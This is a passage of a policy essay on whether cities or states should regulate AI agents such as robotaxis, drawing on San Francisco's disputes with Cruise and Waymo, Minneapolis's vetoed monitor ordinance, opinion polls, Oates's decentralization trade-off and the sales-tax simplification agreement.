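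If she then moved to Illinois and told the agent that the debt had left her hopeless, the state's therapy act would limit how a company could offer to help her. A sector regulator's authority also ends at a border, so Doctronic must check that its patients are in Utah. The agent must identify both what she is asking for and where she is. Her city matters mainly for the rent, because she may need local aid to keep her home.

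## Whether cities know more and represent residents better

San Francisco has had driverless taxis longer than almost any other city, and its officials filed many of their warnings about them with state regulators. Comparing those public warnings with later events is the best available test of whether cities know things about robotaxis that states miss. It is harder to test whether a city's decisions reflect what its residents want, but Minneapolis's attempt to regulate the cars is a useful case, and there are polls of residents in several other cities.

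### San Francisco's objections in 2023

In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission let the robotaxi company Cruise charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco, with 30 cars, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. That December, Cruise asked to serve the whole city around the clock, starting with 100 cars and adding more as it saw fit.

From late May 2022, people in San Francisco called 911 about driverless cars that stopped in traffic and stayed there, some for minutes and some for hours. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, which runs the city's buses and manages its streets, objected to Cruise's request in January 2023. Its *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter* (2023) counted 92 such incidents by the end of 2022. Most involved Cruise, and 88 percent were on streets with bus or rail service.

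The agency asked the state to let Cruise's fleet grow in steps, such as 100, 200 and then 400 cars, rather than refuse the company outright. It also wanted the cars to stay out of the dense city centre and the weekday rush hours until a company had operated for several months without seriously disrupting traffic. It asked the Commission to collect and publish figures on stopped cars.

According to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), Commission staff decided that these were not proper grounds for a protest and treated the document as a comment. When the Commission met on the subject on 7 August 2023, the city had almost 600 reports of trouble. Fire, police and transport officials showed slides there, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), that mention about 50 written reports by the fire department that year of cars interfering with its work.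 Some cars had blocked fire engines, and others had driven into fire scenes. But when the Commission asked how often the cars had stopped unexpectedly, the officials said San Francisco didn't know, because the companies did not disclose it.

Three days later the Commission voted 3–1 to let both Cruise and Waymo charge for rides anywhere in the city at any hour. *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that both companies could already give free driverless rides on the same terms. A refusal would therefore have cost them revenue without taking their cars off the streets.

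The city's evidence was suggestive but not conclusive. SFCTA (2023), the county authority that plans San Francisco's transport, compared more than 600 reported incidents with about 4 million driverless miles, or roughly one report for every 6,700 miles. Nobody keeps a similar count for human drivers, who also double-park and block junctions, so the figure can't show that robotaxis obstructed traffic more often. However, Nicholson and colleagues told the Commission that California's regulators collected no data on how often the cars got in the way of emergency crews. That left the city's incomplete records as the better source on that subject.

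### Why Cruise lost its permit

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in downtown San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information.

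This is weak evidence that San Francisco had been right all along. The city had mostly complained about cars that stopped when they should have kept moving, but this car failed to stay still. The state also acted within about three weeks. Even if the Commission had accepted the city's limits on paid service that August, Cruise could still have offered free rides downtown.

The city's evidence also did little to show which company was better. In its January protest, the agency could not tell whether Waymo drew fewer complaints because its cars drove better or because they drove less. In later comments, SFMTA told the Commission that the situation with Waymo had changed, and it asked for restraint with both Waymo and Cruise. A city veto in 2023 would probably have held back Waymo along with Cruise, though Waymo's crash record in the city has since been much better than human drivers'.

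### The blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. SFCTA reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure seems to count stops rather than cars. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites Waymo's figures, which show that 829 cars made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The car later drove on in 96 percent of cases. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

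Firefighters on their way to the substation found a Waymo blocking the road and had to move it to make room for other crews. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. came upon a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, most of it on hold. One dispatcher's call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company directly.

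Most of that day's 911 calls did not involve the cars, and SFMTA said it was hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout.

City officials had anticipated parts of this. Their 2023 slides listed signal outages among the situations in which the cars needed to respond faster to traffic officers. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for 38 minutes in all, but got no effective response until the mayor texted the company. So the city knew six months before the blackout that the hotline could fail in an emergency. Neither warning was a forecast that hundreds of cars would need help at the same time.

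Waymo said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but that the outage was unusually large. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and said that a surge of requests from the cars had slowed both its remote staff and its hotline. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo says it suspended service at 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after firefighters met the car near the substation. This was too late to prevent the worst of the disruption, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

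Waymo said at the hearing that it had since adjusted its driving system, given hotline staff more training and begun sorting problems by urgency. It would not say how many remote operators it has per car, how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

The state may know more than San Francisco does about where Waymo's cars stop in the city and for how long. Waymo sends the state Commission detailed reports on stoppages but claims confidentiality for them, so the city cannot see them. City staff have the maps of fire stations and bus routes that would make those reports useful for planning, and they have asked the Commission to reject the confidentiality claim.

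### The Fourth of July and Lurie's letter

Waymo's cars got stuck again half a year later, on 4 July 2026, although the traffic lights were working this time. More than 30 of them stopped in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses.

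The city's 2023 slides had also listed special events as a weak point. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches. If so, large crowds alone don't predict gridlock, and a rule that kept robotaxis away from every big event would have denied riders service at the events that went well.

A few weeks later, Lurie, who had long promoted the industry, wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough." He wanted companies to prove that their cars could cope with large crowds and changing traffic patterns before deploying them. KQED noted that a mayor has little authority to set such standards. Lurie did not demand that authority in the letter, which suggests that a city can value its own knowledge highly and still prefer that the state act on it.

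### School buses in Austin

By June 2026, people in Austin, where Texas law bars city rules on robotaxis, had made dozens of complaints about Waymo cars stalling, speeding and crashing, according to FOX 4's *Poll* (2026). The best-documented local complaint was about school buses. By late November 2025, cameras on the Austin school district's buses had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses 19 times that school year, including after the company had updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo declined, but soon announced a software recall.

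This is better evidence that local bodies know more than anything in San Francisco. The district had video that no regulator had, and it proposed a precise limit that would have reduced Waymo's operating time by only a few hours a day. But a limit in Austin would have protected only the children there, and the fault was in software that Waymo uses everywhere.

### What a city's power might have changed

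| Episode | What local officials knew beforehand | Whom they told | Who could act | What a local power might have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion in San Francisco, August 2023 | Cars often stopped in traffic and got in firefighters' way | The Commission | The Commission and the DMV | Slower growth for Cruise and Waymo alike |
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | Cruise's cars had trouble on busy streets, but nobody had warned of this fault | The Commission | The DMV, which suspended the permits | Little, unless the city could also stop free rides |
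| Blackout, December 2025 | Waymo's hotline had failed in June; signal outages were a weak point | Waymo and the Commission | Waymo and the state agencies | A tested emergency plan and a properly staffed hotline |
| Fireworks, July 2026 | Special events were a weak point | The Commission | Waymo, the state agencies, and the city if it closed streets to all cars | No driverless cars near the waterfront that evening |
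| School buses in Austin, 2025 | Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses | Waymo | Waymo and the federal safety regulator | No driverless cars on the roads at bus times |

In most of these cases, local officials documented repeated trouble but did not foresee it. SFMTA wrote that "no one anticipated" the first street obstructions. A state can get much of this knowledge by requiring companies to report stoppages and by sharing the reports with cities, without giving cities any power over permits.

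But information does not guarantee that anyone will respond to it. SFMTA wanted to discuss blocked buses with Cruise in 2022, and the company declined to meet. The agency has since observed that companies work best with local agencies when a permit decision is pending. That is a reason to give cities a formal role in permit decisions, even if the state makes them. For instance, the state could be required to answer a city's evidence before it approves a larger fleet.

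Some of what San Francisco officials feared has not happened. In January 2023, the agency warned that stopped robotaxis "could soon affect a large percentage of all San Francisco travelers". On 13 December 2025, the Saturday before the blackout, Waymo was running a fleet of hundreds, and the agency could identify only six reported incidents. Some incidents surely went unreported, but even several times that number would be far short of what the agency had feared. City officials correctly predicted that the cars would fail in unusual conditions but were too pessimistic about ordinary days.

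### Minneapolis and its human monitors

In Minneapolis, the argument was mainly about whose interests the city should protect. In September 2026, four of the thirteen council members proposed that every driverless taxi carry a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage. The driver would have "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*). Companies would also need a city licence, and the rules would take effect in October 2027. At the time of the proposal, Waymo was still testing its cars in the city with people behind the wheel and had no paying customers there.

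Drivers for Uber and Lyft were among the main supporters. According to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026), council member Jamal Osman argued that drivers spend their earnings in the city, while money spent on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley". Another member, Robin Wonsley, called the monitor a basic protection while the council worked out fuller rules. Council vice president Aisha Chughtai had told the Star Tribune that she would support a ban.

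The ordinance passed a committee 7–4, with two members absent. The full council approved it on 1 October, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. Frey's spokesperson called it "a back door ban" and warned that it would tempt the state to preempt the city, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). The mayor wanted the state to lead, but legislators had failed to agree on a law that spring. It was also unclear whether the city had the legal authority to pass its own.

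FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reported that on 15 October the council failed to override the veto, with seven of the nine votes needed. In neighbouring St. Paul that week, the council took a slower course, asking its planning commission to study issues around the cars, including safety, data-sharing and worker protections.

Both sides in Minneapolis could claim to represent residents. A majority of the council supported the ordinance, and each council member answers to one ward, while the mayor answers to voters across the city. Their disagreement makes it unclear what most residents wanted.

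### What residents tell pollsters

Pollsters might settle such disagreements by asking people whether their city should allow driverless cars. Most polls instead measure whether people would ride in one or think it safe, and someone who would never get into a robotaxi may be happy for a blind neighbour to use one.

GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) comes closest to the question a council faces. GrowSF, a San Francisco advocacy group, asked voters whether they supported "allowing fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads". In September 2023, 44 percent said yes and 51 percent said no. By July 2025, 67 percent said yes. City officials were therefore close to public opinion when they resisted the August 2023 expansion, but the same position would have been far from it two years later.

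GrowSF attributes the change in opinion to familiarity and Waymo's record, though Cruise's disappearance may also have helped. If familiarity did change people's minds, a city that keeps driverless cars out won't see the same change, and it may keep refusing them after it no longer has a good reason to.

The blackout does not seem to have turned San Franciscans against the cars. A 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll, described in Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, found that more than twice as many voters viewed them positively as negatively. Among moderates, 54 percent were in favour and 10 percent against, compared with 25 percent in favour and 30 percent against among progressives. If progressives are more likely to vote in council elections, a council can represent its voters faithfully and still hold views far from those of the average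 resident.

Residents elsewhere are warier. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) found that 9 percent of people in Los Angeles County considered driverless cars safe from accidents. However, only 27 percent said so of private cars and 12 percent of Uber or Lyft, and the difference between Uber or Lyft and driverless cars was not statistically significant. City & State's *Poll* (2026) found that fewer than a third of New Yorkers were interested in a driverless ride. National surveys include YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), Marist Poll (2025) and Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). The Pew figure means that few people are judging from experience.

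| Poll | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrowSF, July 2025 | 802 San Francisco voters | Support or oppose allowing driverless passenger service | 67 percent support, 29 percent oppose |
| Chronicle, in Mass Transit, 2026 | 1,077 registered voters | Opinion of self-driving cars | 42 percent "a good thing", 18 percent negative, 39 percent mixed |
| USC Schaeffer Center, February to May 2026 | 1,280 Los Angeles County residents | How safe the cars are from accidents or injuries | 9 percent "safe" or "very safe" |
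| City & State, January 2026 | 500 New York City residents | Interest in riding in a robotaxi | 32 percent interested |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 1,112 US adult citizens | "How enthusiastic are you, if at all, about the development of driverless cars?" | 32 percent very or somewhat enthusiastic |
| Marist Poll, July 2025 | 1,542 US adults | How likely they are to try a self-driving taxi | 45 percent likely or very likely |
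| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Comfort with riding in a self-driving car | 71 percent at least somewhat uncomfortable |

The Marist figures offer some evidence that preferences differ by place. In big cities, 31 percent of residents said they were very likely to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 14 percent in suburbs and 3 percent in small towns. A single statewide rule would treat these places alike. But the figures also suggest that residents of big cities, where officials have been the most vocal in asking for control, are the most eager to ride.

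Many people who distrust self-driving cars may want stricter rules rather than a ban. The campaign group SAVE-US, which favours tougher standards, polled residents of Austin, Dallas and Houston in 2026. FOX 4 reports that only 36 percent in Austin thought self-driving vehicles were safe, and fewer did in the other two cities. Between 72 and 79 percent supported mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions. In Austin, 73 percent said Tesla should not operate its robotaxis, though that finding applies to only one company.

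None of these polls measured what people in Minneapolis think about human monitors, and none included a question on whether a city or a state should decide. They therefore can't show whether the council or the mayor was closer to residents' wishes, or whether residents care which level of government makes the rules.

### Who speaks at local meetings

Council members rarely have a poll to consult, so they often rely on the people who come to meetings. In *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), the political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick tested how well these people represent their neighbours. They read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston, recorded what each resident said about proposed housing, and matched the speakers to the state's voter list.

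Speakers were older than other voters, more often male and much more likely to own their homes. More than 60 percent of their comments opposed the new housing, and about 15 percent supported it. Voters in the same towns had supported affordable housing far more strongly in a statewide referendum. The referendum was about a state housing law, so some of the gap may reflect people who like housing in general but not on their own street. Even so, officials who judged opinion by the meetings would have badly overestimated the opposition.

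Robotaxi hearings probably have a similar bias towards people with something to lose, though they may be different people. A driver whose income is at risk has a much stronger reason to give up an evening than someone who might save a few dollars on a ride next year. In Minneapolis, the drivers had an organising committee. Their case can still be a good one, since many of them live in the city and losing a job matters more than a slightly cheaper ride. But while a council can see from a full room that some people feel strongly, it can't tell how many others agree with them.

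### Organised interests at the state level

State regulators also hear from organised interests, and companies are better placed at the state level. Cruise's request to serve all of San Francisco drew 39 letters of support and one formal protest, which came from the city government. More than a third of the letters came from business and technology groups, including chambers of commerce, merchants' associations and the industry's trade body. Several others came from organisations for disabled people, who had good reasons of their own to want the service.

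The governor appoints the state's commissioners, so no city's voters can remove them. John Reynolds, one of the three who voted for the expansion, had been a lawyer at Cruise before joining the Commission. This does not prove bias, and a regulator needs some members who understand the industry. But city council members mostly come from local politics, so they are less likely to have such close ties to a robotaxi company.

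But companies do not always win at the state level. California's DMV suspended Cruise within months of the expansion, and in 2026 it ordered Waymo off the freeways. Unions are also strong in state capitals. In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York withdrew a proposal to expand robotaxis beyond New York City, and Rogelberg reports that union leaders were still pressing to contain the fleets. The Chronicle attributes much of the lobbying for tighter rules in California to drivers' unions.

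Moving the decision from a city to a state therefore shifts the advantage from drivers to companies that operate statewide. Drivers are concentrated in cities, where a few thousand of them can affect a council election. A statewide company can afford specialists to follow every state proceeding, and a single state approval lets it operate in many cities.

State procedure also limits which arguments count. Hundreds of people gave their views at the Commission's August 2023 hearing, and opponents seemed slightly more numerous, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). The Commission's president, Alice Reynolds, said it had to decide on the evidence and "the proper scope of our authority". The argument that robotaxis would ruin the taxi trade won seven votes in Minneapolis. A taxi driver could make the same argument to the commissioners, but the companies did not have to rebut it to get their permits.

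## What differing local rules cost and how the cost can be reduced

Even a city that knows its streets well and represents its residents faithfully can make a rule that costs more than it is worth, because companies have to follow it alongside every other city's rules. The economist Wallace Oates analysed the general problem in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), a book about which level of government should provide which public services.

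### Oates's trade-off

Oates assumed that a central government would provide the same level of a service everywhere, which suits some places badly. Local governments can each choose a level that suits their own residents, but they tend to ignore spillovers, the effects of their choices on neighbours. According to *Optimal fiscal federalism*, Oates's "decentralization theorem" holds that local choice is preferable where there are no spillovers. Wallis and Oates, in *Decentralization in the Public Sector*, described the gain from local choice as fitting services to "smaller, more homogeneous groups". Differing local rules for AI agents also create compliance costs for a company that works in many towns, because it must follow every town's rules.

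Suppose one town wants robotaxis to run 2 hours a night and another wants 8. Each town's loss is the square of the difference between the hours it wants and the hours the rule allows, so a rule that is twice as far off does four times the harm. The best single rule for both towns is 5 hours, which gives a total loss of 9 + 9 = 18. Local rules avoid that loss but add a compliance cost *C* and spillover harm *S*, so they are better only if *C* + *S* is less than 18.

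More generally, if the towns' ideals are *g* hours apart, the best single rule costs *g*²/2. The table starts with a compliance cost of 12 and a spillover cost of 4, then changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Cost of one rule | Cost of local rules | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideals of 2 and 8 | 18 | 12 + 4 = 16 | Local rules |
| The towns grow more alike, with ideals of 3 and 7 | 8 | 12 + 4 = 16 | One rule |
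| Compliance then becomes cheaper | 8 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Local rules |

Disagreement within a town does not change the comparison if the town's ideal is the average of what its residents want and each resident's loss grows with the square of the distance between the rule and what they want. Disagreement then adds the same amount to the town's total loss under either system.

A single rule could cause a larger loss than in the example, because a state might not choose the midpoint. If it adopts the larger town's 8 hours, the smaller town alone loses 36. But state control could also cause a smaller loss, since a state agency could set different hours for each town if it knew what they wanted.

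Spillovers can also favour local rules. According to *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”*, this can happen when local governments would spend more on a public good than a central government would, because neighbours also benefit from the higher spending. A strict local safety rule could similarly benefit other places if it led a company to repair software it uses everywhere, much as Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide after California's order.

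### Four kinds of compliance cost

A company first has to pay someone to learn each town's rules, even if the rules turn out to be identical.

It may then have to build variants of its product. A night curfew costs little to implement because it only adds an entry to a schedule. New Jersey's sensor bill would be expensive to comply with because Tesla would need a different car.

A company may obey the strictest rule everywhere to avoid building variants. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argue that national businesses are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws" for this reason. If the robotaxi company in the example ran for only 2 hours in both towns, the second town would lose 36, twice the total loss under the compromise. Local rules would then have led to a uniform rule that is worse than the one a state would have chosen.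 A company is unlikely to do this with hours, which are easy to vary, but it might with hardware or model training.

The strictest rule can also change. Bloomberg Government's *California No Longer Standard-Setter on Privacy* (2026) reports that Maryland and Connecticut have overtaken California on data protection. Both states ban the sale of precise location data and the use of personal data to set personalised prices. A company that built its systems to satisfy California would have to rebuild part of them.

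Finally, a company may stay away, leaving residents without the service. Small towns are most at risk because they have fewer customers to cover the cost of learning the rules.

Some of these costs replace others. A company that obeys the strictest rule everywhere doesn't build variants, and a company that stays away does neither, so adding up all four costs gives too high an estimate.

### Estimates for privacy and AI laws

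No good estimate of the cost of differing city rules on AI agents seems to exist. The closest estimates are for state laws on privacy and AI. The best known comes from *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants Congress to override such laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which published an estimate by Crenshaw and Richards, wants a single federal framework for AI. California's government has also made estimates, which appear in O'Keefe and Frazier's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another think tank.

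| Estimate | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Castro and colleagues, for ITIF | Links industry earnings to a count of privacy restrictions | $98 billion to $112 billion a year in costs outside the state that passed each law, if all 50 states pass one |
| Crenshaw and Richards, for the Chamber | Extends a forecast for Colorado's AI law to the whole country | Up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030 |
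| California, on its consumer privacy act | The state's official impact assessment | About $55 billion in initial compliance costs |
| California, on automated decisions | Programmers' hours multiplied by their pay | $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year |

Castro and colleagues counted how many of 15 kinds of privacy restriction each state had passed. They gave more weight to states with large consumer industries, and to industries that spend more on software per worker. They call the result a "rough cost projection". The projection's main weakness is that it measures how much regulation there is, not how much it varies. Fifty identical laws would get the same score as fifty conflicting ones, although a company could obey the identical laws with one set of procedures.

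State privacy laws are fairly similar. Ash Johnson's *The State of Privacy* (2026), also for ITIF, compared the 21 broad ones and found more significant areas of agreement than of disagreement. So ITIF's headline figure of more than $1 trillion over ten years is not a good measure of what the differences cost.

Crenshaw and Richards started from a Common Sense Institute forecast that Colorado's original AI act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs by 2030, then modelled the effect of applying Colorado's requirements nationwide. They therefore estimated the effect of one strict national rule, which Congress could also impose, rather than the effect of rules that differ by state. Their largest figure depends on the institute's projection that the law would cut productivity by 1 percent. A narrower estimate, based on slower AI investment by small businesses, was a loss of 92,000 jobs.

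California's estimate for automated decisions is easier to check. It assumes that programmers would need 240 to 360 hours to make the changes, at $91.14 an hour. The same study, as posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the state's totals for all businesses, about $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million a year after that. But these are the costs of one state's rule. If each of the other 49 states added a tenth as much work, a company would spend about five times as much on those states as on California. If each state used its own definitions and the company had to start the work again, it would spend 49 times as much. The cost of differing state rules depends mostly on how much of the work must be repeated for each state, which none of these estimates measures.

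There may also be fewer rules than the usual counts imply. Crenshaw and Richards mention over 1,100 AI bills in 2025. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reports that only 12 percent of that year's bills became law, and that 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies. States also copy each other. In 2025, two Democratic states passed laws on companion chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that six Democratic and eight Republican states passed similar laws the next year.

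When towns copy each other's rules, compliance becomes cheaper, but the argument for separate rules becomes weaker. In the worked example, towns lose less under a single rule as they grow more alike.

### What housing shows about local vetoes

American cities have long been able to block new housing. Where many people want to live and councils allow little building, homes sell for far more than they cost to build, and economists generally blame restrictive zoning for part of the difference. They disagree much more about what these local decisions cost the country.

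Hsieh and Moretti (2019) made the most influential estimate in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*. They reasoned that limits on housing keep workers out of cities such as New York and San Francisco, where they would produce most. Using a model of 220 metropolitan areas, they calculated that these limits had lowered American growth by 36 percent between 1964 and 2009. Their earlier working paper had put the figure above 50 percent.

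The estimate has not held up well. In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan found several large miscalculations in the article, which both authors confirmed, as he recounted in *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation* on Bet On It. *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation: Comment* (Greaney 2026) then identified more serious problems. Hsieh and Moretti had reported that looser rules in three productive cities would raise American output by 3.7 percent. When Greaney tried to reproduce this, the model showed output falling, and errors in the original code explained the discrepancy. The result could also change depending on whether people were counted in thousands or millions. With that flaw removed, looser rules did raise output, but by about a hundredth of the original figure.

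Hsieh rejected an earlier version of this critique in a referee report, which Caplan published in Bet On It's *Hsieh Replies to Greaney*. According to Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023), Hsieh argued that Greaney had ignored economy-wide effects, but this did not answer the claim about coding errors. The journal that published the original article has since published Greaney's comment, and the 36 percent figure is no longer good evidence. Zoning may still greatly harm people who pay high rents or can't move to a better job. The episode mainly shows the risk of turning local harms into a national total, which the estimates for privacy and AI laws also try to do.

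Housing and robotaxis are alike in that a council's refusal also hurts outsiders, who have no vote in the city. But the comparison fails in several ways:

- Homeowners may grow richer when a council blocks new homes, so they have a lasting reason to support the veto. Few residents apart from drivers gain money when it blocks robotaxis.
- A block of flats stands for decades, whereas a city can let robotaxis in for six months and then change its mind.
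- Someone who can't find a home may have to live in another region. Someone who can't get a robotaxi can often take a taxi or a bus, although for some disabled people the loss is much greater.
- A refused block of flats doesn't stop the next town from building one. A city that refuses robotaxis can break trips between its neighbours.

The first three differences suggest that vetoes over robotaxis will do less damage than vetoes over housing, but the last suggests they could do more. Software agents that let flats or give advice don't need land or a continuous route, so housing is an even weaker guide to the effects of vetoes over them.

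### How sales tax software copes with thousands of areas

American sales tax is better evidence of what differing local rules cost in themselves. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the US Supreme Court allowed states to make online sellers collect sales tax even if the sellers had no shop or warehouse in the state. *Remote Sales Tax* (2022), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal spending for Congress, puts the number of local areas with such taxes at 10,000 to 12,000.

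Sellers had to learn many small distinctions. Many states exempt a business until it reaches $100,000 in sales or 200 transactions a year. In Illinois, sales of exactly $100,000 end the exemption, but in Indiana sales must exceed $100,000. A business that sells $5 items can reach the 200-transaction limit with $1,000 in sales.

Some states had already built a system for this problem, the Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement, which took effect in 2005 and has 24 member states. Craig Johnson, who runs its governing board, explained how it works to a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Craig Johnson* (2024).

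Each member state publishes its tax rates and the boundaries of its tax areas as files in a common format. It must limit how often local rates and boundaries change, and give notice of changes. It also fills in a standard table showing whether it taxes each kind of product. Software can then find the tax areas that contain a buyer's address and add their rates.

A seller can hand this work to a certified service provider, a company whose software the member states test at least quarterly. The provider calculates the tax, files the returns and passes on the money. According to the Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board's *Certified Service Providers*, the service is free to sellers in states where they qualify, generally those where they have no physical presence. The states pay the provider by letting it keep a share of the tax.

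The system also protects sellers from liability. If a state's file contains the wrong rate, a seller who relied on it does not owe the difference. If the provider's software causes the error, the provider is liable, as long as the seller gave the provider complete and accurate information. Without this protection, a careful seller would still have to check every rate, and the shared files would save much less work.

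Software could work cheaply only after member states had adopted common definitions, given up separate local administration and, with few exceptions, made cities tax the same products as the state. Cities kept the power to choose their rate, since software can handle differences in numbers at lower cost than differences in what words mean.

The agreement may also have helped the states in court. In *Wayfair*, the justices listed South Dakota's membership among the features of its law that seemed designed to avoid an undue burden on trade between states. Cities that want to keep their own rules for AI agents therefore have a reason to make those rules easy to follow.

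### What small sellers still pay

Many sellers find the system expensive. One of the 14 businesses GAO interviewed, with about $20 million a year in receipts, paid $8,000 for tax software and $43,000 to connect it to its other systems. Another spent $2.25 on compliance for every dollar of tax it collected in 33 states. A third found an error in its software code that cost it almost $250,000 on top of the tax it owed, and had to file at least 350 amended returns. National Taxpayers Union's *Congress Explores Relief for Small Businesses Impacted by SCOTUS Wayfair Decision* reports that a New Hampshire coin dealer paid $225,000 up front and about $50,000 a year afterward.

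Fourteen businesses are too few to give an average, and those with the worst experiences may be the most willing to talk. But their accounts show that software saves only part of the work, because a business must still determine where it has to register and which tax category its product belongs in. Some sellers avoided certain states, and others moved all their sales to marketplaces such as Amazon, which handle the tax but charge a fee. Small landlords who use AI letting agents might similarly come to depend on a few large platforms that can manage local rules for them.

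The simplified system also covers only part of the country. California, Texas and New York are not members. *Small Business Relief vs. Wayfair*, by the accounting firm Frazier & Deeter, notes that all 24 member states joined before the ruling. Once states could collect the tax without simplifying their rules, they had less reason to join. A state that wants its cities to simplify their rules for AI agents should therefore make simplification a condition of giving them the power to set those rules.

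Sales tax errors are also easier to correct than many errors by AI agents. A seller can pay the missing tax later, with interest, but a robotaxi using an outdated file may drive into a parade.

### Remedies for AI agents

A common format for local rules would mainly reduce the cost of learning them. It would work well for hours, boundaries and fleet caps, which are easy to express as data, and badly for a duty to take "reasonable care" near schools. The Computing Research Association's *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) treats the legal text as authoritative and its computer-readable version as a supporting aid. If the two differ, a deployer that followed the computer-readable version could be fined. A city could solve this as the tax states did, by promising not to fine anyone who relied on its official file.

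AI may also make ordinary legal text much cheaper to follow. Ohm (2025) argues in *Toward Compliance Zero* that AI will cut compliance costs almost to nothing. O'Keefe and Frazier also expect these costs to fall, but by less. They distinguish paperwork, which AI can take over, from the cost of changing a product. For example, an AI system can read New Jersey's bill in seconds, but a carmaker would still have to pay to install any sensor it requires.

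O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some AI regulations take effect only when software can do most of the compliance work cheaply. A state could adapt the idea by making a city's AI rule binding only after the city has published it in the common format. Cities would then have a strong reason to publish, though small cities might need the state's help.

Model ordinances reduce the number of different rules. Suppose that five towns want robotaxis for 2 hours a night and five want them for 8. A single 5-hour rule would leave every town 3 hours from what it wants. Two model ordinances would give every town what it wants, and a company would have two rules to learn instead of ten. However, it is hard to get cities to adopt a model and keep it unchanged. According to IAPP's *Projected $1T compliance costs for state privacy law patchwork*, Nebraska was the first state to consider a model privacy act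 from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to share. Most states with broad privacy laws have followed Virginia's instead (Crenshaw, 2026). States also change the laws they copy. Illinois's law for the most advanced AI models is based on California's and New York's, but it adds compulsory outside audits from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). A good model ordinance would let cities change the numbers but not the definitions.

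Approving applications automatically when a city misses a deadline can reduce delay. Federal rules already set a 60-day deadline of this kind for some changes to existing mobile phone masts. Automatic approval suits decisions that a city can easily reverse, such as where robotaxis may wait for passengers. It is dangerous for decisions about safety, because a company could win approval by submitting more paperwork than a small planning office can review in time. It also does nothing about refusals, and a city short of time may refuse an application just to act before the deadline.

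Cities could also recognise each other's approvals. Members of the sales tax agreement accept a common certificate from tax-exempt buyers, so a seller doesn't have to collect a different one for each state. For robotaxis, a city could accept another's finding that a company has trained local fire crews properly or has a working hotline, but it should not have to accept another city's judgement about its own junctions. Companies might seek approval from the most lenient city first, so recognition needs a shared minimum standard and a way for a city to withdraw it when an approved company performs badly.

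The most effective remedy is probably to limit what cities may regulate. If a state let cities control hours, kerbs, fees and temporary closures but kept control of vehicle design and driving skill, no company would have to build a different car for each town. That would remove the most expensive differences, and software could handle most of the rest. Sales tax works in roughly this way, with cities choosing the rate but not the definitions.

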